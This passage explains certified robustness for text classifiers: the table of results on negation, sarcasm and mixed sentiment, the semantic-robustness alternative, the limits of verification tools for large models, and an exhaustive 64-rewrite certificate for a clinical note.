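| Fully connected: mixed sentiment | 47% | 29% | 28% |
| Fully connected: sarcasm | 51% | 43% | 44% |
| Convolutional: negation | 38% | 50% | 47% |
| Convolutional: mixed sentiment | 48% | 54% | 45% |
| Convolutional: sarcasm | 48% | 64% | 17% |

The convolutional networks improved on negation, but only to about the level of guessing. Their sarcasm scores varied so much between models that the apparent gain in the middle column is not reliable. Without any certified training, BERT scored 79% on negation, 70% on mixed sentiment and 85% on sarcasm. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suspect its extensive pretraining was responsible.

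One proposed alternative is to test "semantic robustness." A linguistic rule generates new sentences with their correct labels, which may differ from the original's, and the model must do about as well on these as on ordinary text. For example, a negation rule turns "the movie was good" into "it is false that the movie is good" and expects the opposite label. This directly tests for excessive invariance, where a model keeps the same prediction even though the meaning has changed. However, the test measures average performance on a sample, so it lacks a formal certificate's guarantee that no failure exists.

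That guarantee is the main reply to their criticism. Certified training is not meant to teach a model about sarcasm, and poor results outside $S(x)$ do not invalidate a proof about inputs inside it. Huang and colleagues note that new attacks routinely break defences that lack a proof. In one of their examples, an attack gets a spam message past an ordinary classifier by inserting two words. Their certificate for the same message covers any three edits, so it rules out this attack and every other one within that limit. The message is still spam after the insertions, so the developer wants the label to stay the same.

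Current verification tools can also produce such proofs only for relatively small networks. According to Casadio and colleagues, the best tools handle networks with tens of millions of parameters, while BERT's base version has about 110 million and large language models have billions. They suggest placing a small verified classifier in front of a language model to send medical questions to a tightly controlled system. The software can check with little computation whether a new question's vector lies in a verified region. If it does, the classifier is guaranteed to treat the question as medical, but the certificate does not cover what the rest of the system does.

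A certificate for clinical text may be useful even if it covers only a small set of rewrites, and a set that small can be checked without interval bounds. The running example is a note with six abbreviations. If an expert approves one expansion for each, the note has $2^6 = 64$ versions, from the original to rewrite A, which expands them all. A tester can run the classifier on all 64. If the output never changes, this proves robustness for the whole set, provided the classifier always gives the same output for the same text. The proof does not cover rewrites B, C and D. The expert still has to know that "MI" meant a heart attack in this note, because the proof would be equally valid if the list wrongly expanded it to "mitral insufficiency".
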